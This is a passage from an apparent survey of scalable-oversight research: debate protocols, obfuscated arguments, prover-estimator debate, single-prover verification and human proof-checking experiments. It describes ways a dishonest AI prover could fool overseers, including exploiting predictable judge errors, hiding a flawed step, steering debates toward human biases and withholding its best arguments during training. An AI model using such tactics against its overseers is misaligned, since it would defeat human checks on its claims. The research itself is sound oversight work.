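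A dishonest debater can cheat in new ways when chance is involved. Irving and colleagues noticed that Alice could choose the random events in a simulation so that each looked plausible but together they produced a wildly improbable outcome. In the 2023 protocol, each debater therefore supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum determines what happens. The result is truly random as long as at least one of the two numbers is.

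Alice could also shift every probability by an amount too small to notice. If each of 1,000 judgements shifts by a tenth of a percentage point, together they could completely change the answer. To rule this out, the theorem requires the calculation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, which is about 4,100 for 17 million steps.

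Even with K = 1, the fixed number of judgements is large. With the constants printed in the protocol, settling a single dispute takes about 20 million. Proofs like this seldom aim for the best constants, and the protocol's formal version in Lean uses different ones, so a more careful analysis may need fewer. But the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600 in a probability, which takes many raters. The protocol also guarantees the right side only a 60% chance of winning. Raising that to 99% would require the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates.

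### Judges who are wrong

Errors that most people share are a more serious problem than noise in their judgements. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the theorems on debate and the later ones on single provers treat human judgements as defining what is correct, so a fallacious step counts as correct if most people would approve it.

A judge's mistakes do more harm in a debate if the debaters can predict them. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 0.1% of good steps. If she checks every step of a correct 1,000-step proof, she accepts the proof only 37% of the time. In a debate she checks only one step, so if her mistakes are random, she accepts the proof 99.9% of the time. But if she would reject the same steps every time and Bob knows which, he will point to one whenever the proof contains any, and the chance that she accepts it falls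 back to 37%. Debate still saves her 999 checks, but it no longer protects an honest prover from her wrongly rejecting good steps. Alice can also use her knowledge of the judge's mistakes to hide a flaw. Training rewards both debaters for learning to predict these mistakes.

Alice can respond by breaking the disputed step into smaller ones, which helps if the judge is more reliable on smaller steps. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a human who makes mistakes while questioning a single AI system, but applying them requires already knowing upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying out the check.

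### Doing without the opponent

Debate depends heavily on the assumption that one debater is honest. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), a verifier with two provers, one of them honest, needs to consult the oracle only once. The first time the provers disagree, the verifier looks up the answer, learns which one is lying, and relies on the other from then on. If both lie in the same way, they never disagree, so the verifier never consults the oracle.

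Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that anyone can count on having two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of them truthful. They study what a verifier can do with one untrusted prover when the calculation consults an oracle, such as human judgement. For some calculations, the verifier can't do much. They cite an impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which rests on the observation that if the result depends on every oracle answer being right, a verifier without an opponent's help has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore identify two conditions that make the task easier.

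The first is *robustness*. A calculation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers and proves that the claimed result follows from them. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the verifier can detect the false result by checking a random sample. With 10,000 human judgements and ε = 1%, a sample of 200 would miss every wrong answer less than 14% of the time, and a sample of 1,375 would do so less than once in a million times.

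In the most efficient version of this protocol, cryptography prevents the prover from changing its list, so the guarantee covers only provers that can't break the cryptography. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether relying on cryptography is prudent now that AI systems are challenging cryptographic assumptions. They instead have the overseer run the model on her own machine, where she can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Because the restored model has no memory of the earlier question, it can't adapt its next answer to it.

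They tested this on a program that asks an image classifier about many partial views of a digit and takes a majority vote. The verifier needed 74 to 80 queries whether there were 256 views or 67 million, and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere the overseer doesn't restore, which would rule out many AI agents with access to files or the internet.

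A majority vote is an ideal case, however, because changing its result typically meant changing about 30% of the answers. An ordinary proof is close to the worst case, because a single bad step can invalidate it. If a proof has n steps and each needs a human judgement, ε must be less than 1/n, and a random sample large enough to be safe is no smaller than the proof. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with a chain of steps. If k people judge each step, changing about k/2 of the nk answers, a fraction of only 1/(2n), still overturns one step and therefore the conclusion.

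The same problem affects their opening example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use this example, and mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. A contract that one comma can ruin isn't robust. A random sample of passages would probably miss the comma, but an opponent who pointed to it would help. Single-prover methods suit conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, none of them essential.

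The second condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which lets the trick behind Shamir's theorem work again. The verifier then needs only one query, at a random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, so the protocol could help check a model's claims about a large fixed collection of records. But the verifier must be able to query the polynomial at points that don't correspond to any real question, and people can't answer those queries. The protocol also relies on cryptography.

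### From theorems to trained models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their theorem about noisy judgements in Lean, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics, but the proof doesn't show that real judges and models fit its definitions. The theorem establishes that some honest strategy wins more often than it loses without too much computation, but not that training will find that strategy. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why training two agents against each other should settle on the best play. They describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to spot lies because they no longer meet any, so the first agent to start lying again wins.

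A model might also withhold its best arguments during training so that training can't reinforce them. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, lists this as an open problem, along with systematic human error, and calls every current debate protocol insufficient in at least some way. The agenda cites *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the assumptions that a debate-based safety argument would need.

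Theorems are most useful in practice when they rule something out. The impossibility proof shows that every method with a single prover fails on some calculations, which no experiment could show, so researchers don't need to look for one that works on everything. Theorems that prove a method works also help explain failures. If an honest debater keeps losing, the judge, the debaters or the task must violate one of the theorem's assumptions, and researchers can test those assumptions one at a time.

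The 2023 protocols assume that Bob can find Alice's error by running the calculation himself and comparing it with hers. This assumption is especially doubtful for ordinary arguments, such as those in economics or medicine, where there is no calculation to run. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false and still not know which step is wrong. Alice can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a problem that a newer protocol called prover-estimator debate tries to solve.

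## Theory: arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano discovered this problem in debates between people, which they described in *Debate update* (2020). One person defended the right answer to a physics problem, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics picked the winner. They accepted only judges who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change what their words meant partway through, so Barnes and Christiano tightened the rules, for instance by making both sides commit to explicit claims. Even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument out of reasonable-looking steps. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the bad step, and the dishonest debater didn't know where it was either.

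Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Bob, who is honest, shows that it isn't prime with a standard test that he proves reliable. Alice picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. Bob knows that at least one of her two claims is false, but his test shows only that factors exist, not where they are. If he could always tell which claim was false, he could close in on the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

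Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that testing a number is easy and factoring it is hard. Debaters had no such explanation to offer in the physics debates. An experienced physicist may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer because she has seen many similar problems, but she can't use that experience to identify the wrong step in an unfamiliar argument, and she can't easily pass it on to a layman.

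The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments each had around 30 claims, even with less than half of the argument written out. Where these arguments ended, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

### A thousand steps, one of them false

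Simple logic can produce such an argument for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that nobody can settle and makes two assertions, that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's two assertions is false, and Bob can't tell which without settling A. She then replaces each assertion P with two new ones, using a new unsettled statement B each time. The first is that if B is true, so is P, and the second is that if the first is true, so is P. When P is true, both are true. When P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds, counting the first split, she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false. The halving argument requires Bob to trace the error through all ten splits, and he would have to settle an open question at each one. If he guesses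 instead, he reaches the false assertion in about one debate in a thousand.

Now suppose an argument has exactly 1,000 steps, one of them false, and everyone thinks each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Suppose also that the judge can settle any single step by examining it closely. Bob can do no better than name a step at random. 999 times out of 1,000, the judge finds nothing wrong with that step and Alice wins. If the judge began undecided between a correct argument and one with a single flaw, finding nothing wrong raises her confidence that the argument is correct from 50% to 50.025%. For a 95% chance of finding the flaw, she would have to check 950 steps.

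The probabilities of the steps don't tell her much about the conclusion:

| How the doubts about the steps are related | Chance that all 1,000 steps are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is false | 0% |
| The doubts are independent | 37% |
| The steps are all true or all false together | 99.9% |

In every row, each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Even if all 1,000 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can say that one of them must be wrong and that he doesn't know which. An honest Bob would say the same about a flawed argument, so the judge may be unable to tell a correct argument from a flawed one. A judge who believes Bob will reject every argument of this kind, and a judge who believes Alice will accept nearly all the false ones.

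Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. Their evidence was a small set of physics questions, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Even so, Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments as one requirement of their debate-based safety case.

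### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

The main reply relieves Bob of having to find the false step. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025, he only has to say how likely each step is. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

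1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
3. Alice wins or loses money according to how far the new probability is from the old one, and in which direction.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and it becomes the current claim.

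Alice's payoff in a round is s × a × (v − p), where s is the stake, p is Bob's old probability for the claim, and v is the new one. The value of a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right". Whatever she wins, Bob loses. When a claim is simple enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces v. Alice also gets a small payment at the start, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability.

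Suppose Alice presents the flawed 1,000-step argument in a single round. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99.9%, and adds that exactly one step is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice wins nothing from the comparison. She then picks a step and bets that 99.9% is too low. If the step is true she wins 0.1% of the stake, and if it is false she loses 99.9% of it. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is, she wins 999 times for every time she loses, and her average gain is zero. The opening payment is also zero because Bob gave her answer a probability of 0%, so she would have earned more by telling the truth.

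For this to work in general, Alice must be unable to profit by betting against Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can produce such probabilities without solving the subproblems. In their proof, Bob starts with uniform guesses. Whenever Alice can bet in a way that beats his probabilities on average, a procedure adjusts them to remove her advantage, and after a limited number of adjustments she has none left. Nobody could run this procedure, because every adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The computation he needs also grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so in practice Alice would have to spread her 1,000 steps over several rounds.

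### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a correct argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but he again claims that exactly one is false, giving each step a 99.9% chance of being true and the conclusion 0%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but whichever step Alice picks, he is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she wins almost nothing.

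The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be *ρ-stable*: if Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the main claim is within ρε of the truth. The stakes rise by the same factor ρ each round, so Bob loses in the next round whatever he gains by misstating his probabilities in this one. For the 1,000-step argument, ρ is 1,000. Raising the stakes a thousandfold each round would make the reward for honesty at the start so small that training would need a huge number of debates to detect it.

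*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stable argument. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the papers in a field support it. She says that two thirds do, which is 66 if there are 99 papers. The majority disappears only if at least 17 of those 66 fail to support the assumption, so to deny her conclusion outright, Bob must be wrong by at least 26 percentage points about at least one paper. If she says instead that 50 of the 99 support it, a single mistake overturns the conclusion.

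| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 of the 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 of the 50 | 50 | 2% |
| All 1,000 steps hold | 1 of the 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The robustness that Chen and colleagues require for checking a single prover is a special case of stability. An argument that survives errors in up to 1% of its parts has a ρ of at most about 100.

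The definition of stability is easy to get wrong. The first version of the prover-estimator paper required each subclaim's probability to be close to the truth *given the earlier subclaims*, and its main theorem was mistaken as a result. Suppose Bob lies that exactly one of 1,000 steps is false. If the first 999 are true, his lie implies that the last must be false, so he gives it a conditional probability of 0% when the truth is 100%. The old definition considered only small changes in these conditional probabilities, so it missed lies of this kind. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

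Li and colleagues, who all worked on the corrected paper, have since simplified the protocol. Alice states her subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If Alice is lying, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another false claim. If each of the 99 papers rests on 99 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but a debate catches the lie at least once in 59 tries on average. The new protocol also makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the earlier one guarantees this only on average and against a well-trained opponent.

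They also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about the basic claims is to ask how a person would judge them. For the 1,000-step argument, Bob and the judge would need at least 900 of these judgements between them to be right 95% of the time. In this model, Barnes and Christiano were right that long, fragile arguments need a nearly complete search. Bob can do better only if he knows something more about the steps, as a mathematician does when she sees at once that a lemma can't be true.

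### Objections to the protocol

Barnes raised the most direct objection to Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language summary of the paper. She was impressed by the mathematics but said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her 2020 post, and that the paper's title was a bit misleading. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes thought the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. According to the 2026 paper, its protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejects both. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, thought the result should still matter to people who hadn't realised that the protocol gives up usefulness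 but not safety.

How much usefulness it gives up depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say true claims have them whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim, but they doubt that a judge can always tell whether evidence is independent. Ten studies that use the same faulty data set, for example, are not independent. Barnes has also become less sure that the problem is common. She now finds it plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments would have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

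Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the 1,000-step example, she could then point to her own false step, say that Bob's 99.9% is too high, and collect nearly the whole stake. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that it fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. This is a serious restriction, although developers can train a model against a copy of itself.

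Charlie Steiner pointed out that people's judgements may be consistently biased, for instance against unpleasant claims. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer every debate to exploit the bias. Irving called this a big issue that a protocol can only partly fix. His example was using such methods to supervise AI research on safety, where people love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work.

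### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both the prover and the estimator. They used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and replaced the human judge with stronger models. Their main runs used a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and they also tried versions with three and eight billion. They updated the estimator after every batch to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch.

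Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover behaved almost exactly as it had before training, with average rewards mostly below zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it, but their experiment can't establish that. The models they tested couldn't yet break a claim into relevant parts, so they weren't playing the game the theorem describes, and the largest was tiny by 2026 standards. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The result does show that rewarding the two players roughly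 as the theory prescribes isn't enough to make weak models learn their roles.

Tests with stronger models have so far used simpler forms of debate. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose solutions and criticise them in one or two exchanges. It names protocols that split problems into subclaims as a next step. The critics could not reason privately, and they sometimes reported several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust them. An honest Bob who guesses at the bad step would give the judge the same reason to distrust him.

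### Why a formal proof has nowhere to hide a bad step

By the definition above, a formal proof is extremely unstable. This does no harm because the kernel checks every step, so Alice can't hide a bad inference among a thousand good ones. Stability matters only when a judge examines a small part of an argument and has to draw a conclusion about the rest.

Lean also stops Alice from making unproved assertions, which are what make obfuscation easy. In a debate, she can assert that RSA-2048 has no factor in a certain range and wait for Bob to object. In Lean she would have to prove it, and if the statement is false, a correct kernel will reject every attempt. To formalise the 1,024 assertions about F, she would also have to prove the 1,023 true ones, which would mean settling questions she chose because nobody could settle them. The drawback is that an honest prover has to write out the whole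 proof as well. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation but has a similar drawback, while recursive debate was supposed to handle arguments too long to write out.

A person can sometimes check every step without a kernel. Reading 1,000 steps would take about 17 hours at a minute per step, but about four working years if each step took an expert a day. The reader must also recognise the false step, and one that looked 99.9% likely to everyone beforehand may still look fine to her, whereas a kernel doesn't rely on how plausible a step looks.

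Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This combination would still not cover arguments that have no formal statement and fail if any one step fails, such as the case for a plan that works only if forty conditions all hold. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to verify.

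## Experiments with people as step checkers

Debate saves the judge most of the work, but a person still has to judge a step at the end, and few experiments measure how reliably people do that. Most of the relevant ones come from mathematics education, where the aim is to help students learn from proofs, so researchers usually give students a correct proof and test how well they understood it. An overseer, by contrast, doesn't know whether the proof is correct. A reader can describe a proof's main idea and still miss that one line divides by zero, or catch that error without being able to explain the main idea.

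### Leron's structured proofs

Leron published his format in 1983, ten years before Lamport's paper, and also called proofs written in it structured proofs. He wrote each proof in levels. The top level outlines the main idea, and each lower level fills in details left out above. Between levels he could add a passage, which he called an elevator, to explain where an idea comes from.

His example proves that there are infinitely many *triadic* primes, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do:

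- Level 1 supposes that there are only finitely many and promises a number M that none of them divides, but that has a triadic prime factor. That would be a contradiction.
- The elevator explains how to choose M. Multiplying all the triadic primes together, then by 4, and adding 1 doesn't guarantee a triadic factor. Adding 3 instead does, but then 3, which is itself a triadic prime, divides the result. Leaving 3 out of the product fixes this.
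- Level 2 defines M this way and checks that it has both properties.
- Level 3 proves a fact that level 2 used: if several numbers each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so does their product.

Lamport puts each subproof directly below the step it supports and requires writers to name the facts they use. Leron defers the support to a later level and has no rule about what a line may cite, so results for his format don't automatically apply to Lamport's.

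Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested Leron's format on 300 mathematics students from 50 leading US departments. Each student read one of two proofs, either the one about triadic primes or a calculus proof that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x only when x = 0. A third of the students, chosen at random, read an ordinary line-by-line version, and the rest read Leron's. They then answered questions without looking back at the proof. The table gives the share who answered correctly, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences:

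| Question | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, Leron | Primes, ordinary | Primes, Leron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63% | 76%* | 67% | 74% |
| Transfer the method to a new problem | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Say how a claim is justified or used | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63%* |

The questions about justification come closest to what a step checker does, and Leron's format didn't help with them. On the primes proof his readers did 14 points worse, though with so few students that could be chance. The better summaries could be luck too. That difference only just reached significance, and if the format made no difference at all, at least one of nine independent comparisons would still look significant 37% of the time. (The students answered nine questions across the two proofs, two of which the table averages.)

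In interviews, five of six students complained that Leron's proofs jumped around, as had nine of twelve in a pilot. One student kept forgetting what claim 2c was by the time he reached its proof, and drew arrows on the page to keep track. Lamport's layout should cause less of this trouble. A checker has the proof in front of her, whereas the 300 students answered from memory. Those students had also read ordinary proofs for years and had probably never seen one of Leron's.

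Half of the students who read Leron's version read a description of the format first. Of these, 33 viewed the format favourably and 21 unfavourably, compared with 20 and 37 of those who got no description. But the students who got the description did slightly worse on every question except those about summaries. Whether readers like a format seems to be a poor guide to whether it helps them.

### Who explains the steps

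The same thing happened with *e-Proofs*, which Lara Alcock designed for her analysis students at Loughborough University. An e-Proof shows a complete proof on a screen, greys out everything but the lines under discussion, links them with boxes and arrows, and plays a recorded explanation. Students rated it highly, giving it an average of 25.5 out of 32 in a survey of 38 students. In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) randomly assigned 21 students to study an e-Proof and 28 to study the same proof on paper, all for fifteen minutes. The two groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards. When they took it again two weeks later, the e-Proof group's average had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 and the paper group's by 1.3.

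A second study, which tracked students' eye movements, suggested a reason. When the commentary wasn't playing, e-Proof readers put less effort into the proof than readers who had only the text. Effort matters for an overseer, even if remembering the proof two weeks later may not, because she may check a step less carefully when an AI attaches a fluent explanation to it. Roy and colleagues didn't test this, because their students were learning a theorem and had no reason to doubt it.

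Making readers supply the explanations worked better. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis taught students to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines or what they already knew. The training took 15 to 20 minutes, and the control groups spent a similar time reading about the history of triangles or about time management.

| Setting | Students | Result |
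|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, explaining aloud | 76 | 18.2 out of 28 with training, 14.2 without |
| Laboratory, with eye tracking | 28 | 7.6 out of 10 with training, 5.6 without |
| Lectures | 107 | 0.41 standard deviations better straight away, 0.35 after 20 days |

In the first experiment, trained students gave about twice as many real explanations as untrained students (11.5 against 5.8). A larger share of the untrained students' other comments were remarks like "OK, this makes sense". The eye tracker showed trained students moving between lines more often, which would fit with them looking for the reasons behind each line.

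Hodds and colleagues suspect that students miss errors in proofs mainly because they don't read thoroughly. If so, the training should also help students find errors, but the tests measured only comprehension. Asking people to look for errors may not be enough to change how they read. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to understand one proof and judge whether another was valid. The readers' eye movements hardly differed between the two tasks.

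*Augmented Proof* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well secondary school pupils find and correct mistakes in geometry proofs. The proofs were set out in two columns, with statements on one side and reasons on the other. Some pupils used an interface that also organised the information around familiar arrangements of lines and angles in the diagram, and they did significantly better than the rest. This is encouraging for anyone designing a display for overseers. However, both groups had proofs that were already split into steps with reasons, so the benefit came from how the interface organised the steps. The experiment doesn't show whether splitting a proof into steps helps.

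### Mathematicians don't always agree

Inexperience may not fully explain why students misjudge short proofs, because research mathematicians sometimes misjudge them too. Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four short, undergraduate-level arguments in number theory, and without help the students did no better than guessing. The Seldens believed that mathematicians would agree almost uniformly. Keith Weber then showed the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians, who were unanimous about only two. One mathematician dissented on another, and two dissented on the remaining one. If the majority was right every time, three of the 32 verdicts (9%) were wrong.

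In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock describe both studies and report similar disagreement in their own, which compared mathematicians with beginning students. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between neighbouring lines, apparently trying to work out why one followed from the other.

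In the largest of these studies, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a single argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were also more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they had usually found a flaw, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one.

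Other evidence makes this look less alarming. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians evaluate five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they recognised as unusual, but largely agreed about typical proofs. According to research reviewed by Roy and colleagues, mathematicians also tend to notice plainly false statements and arguments that prove the converse of the theorem. Their disputes are about how large a gap a proof may leave for the reader to fill. Finer steps should help, because anyone who objects to a gap can ask the prover to fill it.

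Weber found that when mathematicians reading a proof couldn't see why a line followed, they sometimes tested it on a few examples or made up an informal argument for it. This is a sensible way to read an honest colleague's work, but a dishonest prover could exploit it by choosing a false step that holds in all the cases a reader is likely to try.

Readers are also influenced by who they think wrote a proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments and judged identical ones differently depending on whether the supposed author was another mathematician or an undergraduate. An overseer who trusts a capable AI will pass gaps that she would question in a student's work. Hiding the author's identity would at least make her apply the same standard to both.

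### One judge, one step

These readers all saw the whole proof. In an experiment that Ought published in January 2020, the judges of the longest arguments each saw only part of the argument. This experiment is the most direct test of factored verification with people, and unlike the studies of proofs, it included arguments written to support a false claim.

An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about the film, such as that it takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a small tree of subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

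The judges never saw the review. One judge might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Another might see one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimate how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. The experiment tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim, with no evidence. At depth 1, they saw the claim and quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims, which made an average of 4.2 steps:

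| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted. (The figures for depths 0 and 1 include two further trees.)

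The precision of 0.91 is based on only eleven accepted claims, ten of them true, so the 95% confidence interval for long-run precision runs from 59% to nearly 100%. Precision also depends on how many of the claims are true to begin with. If only one claim in ten had been true, the same error rates would have given a precision of 54%.

Ought also waited until it had seen the results to choose whose estimate would count for each step and how high that estimate had to be. For each depth, the researchers picked the combination that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, this meant taking roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step and requiring it to exceed 23%, so a single sceptic could veto the step. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

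Recall would be even lower for longer arguments. If false alarms are independent, accepting 42% of true claims over about four steps implies a false-alarm rate of about 19% per step. At that rate, checkers would accept a correct twenty-step argument less than 2% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that dividing the arguments helped, either. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so any benefit from division would have to appear as higher accuracy at depth 2 than at depth 1. Accuracy rose from 65% to 69%, which is too small a difference to mean much with about 50 claims. No one judged the depth-2 trees whole, so we can't tell how much the judges lost by seeing one step at a time.

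### Why judges varied, and what they missed

Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely. Many steps were short but not simple, because judges had to weigh a quote against a rebuttal or decide whether a claim's exact wording went further than its evidence. They also had to interpret quotes without context. For example, one false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. The full review made clear they were adults, but a judge who saw only the quotes had to guess.

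Averaging the judges' estimates would have cancelled random variation, but not their shared tendency to believe what they read. On most steps their average was above 50%, even where the expert knew that the claim was false. Although some true claims seemed obvious to everyone, the judges never all found a false claim obviously false. Letting one sceptic veto a claim therefore caught more false claims than averaging did.

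Ought examined the procedure's errors under a more ordinary setting, in which about three quarters of the judges had to rate each step above 50%. With this setting, the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had reached the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim contradicted this, so the subclaims didn't establish the claim, though together they seemed to. In Lamport's terms, the error was in the Q.E.D. step, where the checker has to decide whether the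 other steps are enough to prove the claim.

The second expert could see the problem but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review and the problem was something the review didn't say. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations but hadn't tried it. An expert who could say "nothing here shows that the politics pleased him" would probably have exposed the error.

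In the high-school activists example, the judges may have made no mistake. The quotes alone made the claim more likely than not, but the full review made it less than 10% likely. Evidence against the claim, such as a mention that one activist was a college graduate, was scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and no 200-character quote could sum it up. Better judges wouldn't fix this if they still saw only the quotes.

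The same problem also led to rejections of true claims. In six of the twelve false rejections, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. One review praised a film by describing its heroine's bad luck. She has to deal with a racist at the nursing home where she works, and a stranger in a bar gives away a plot twist in the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence shows this. The experts' mistakes in writing the claims or trees also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections. A more capable prover could avoid many of those mistakes, but it would still need a way to convey the effect of a whole paragraph.

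Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth. It also hoped eventually to have novices spot-check experts' arguments in fields the novices knew nothing about. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on the experiment, returned to factored verification with George in 2023, using language models instead of people as the checkers.

### Dividing the work as well as the checking

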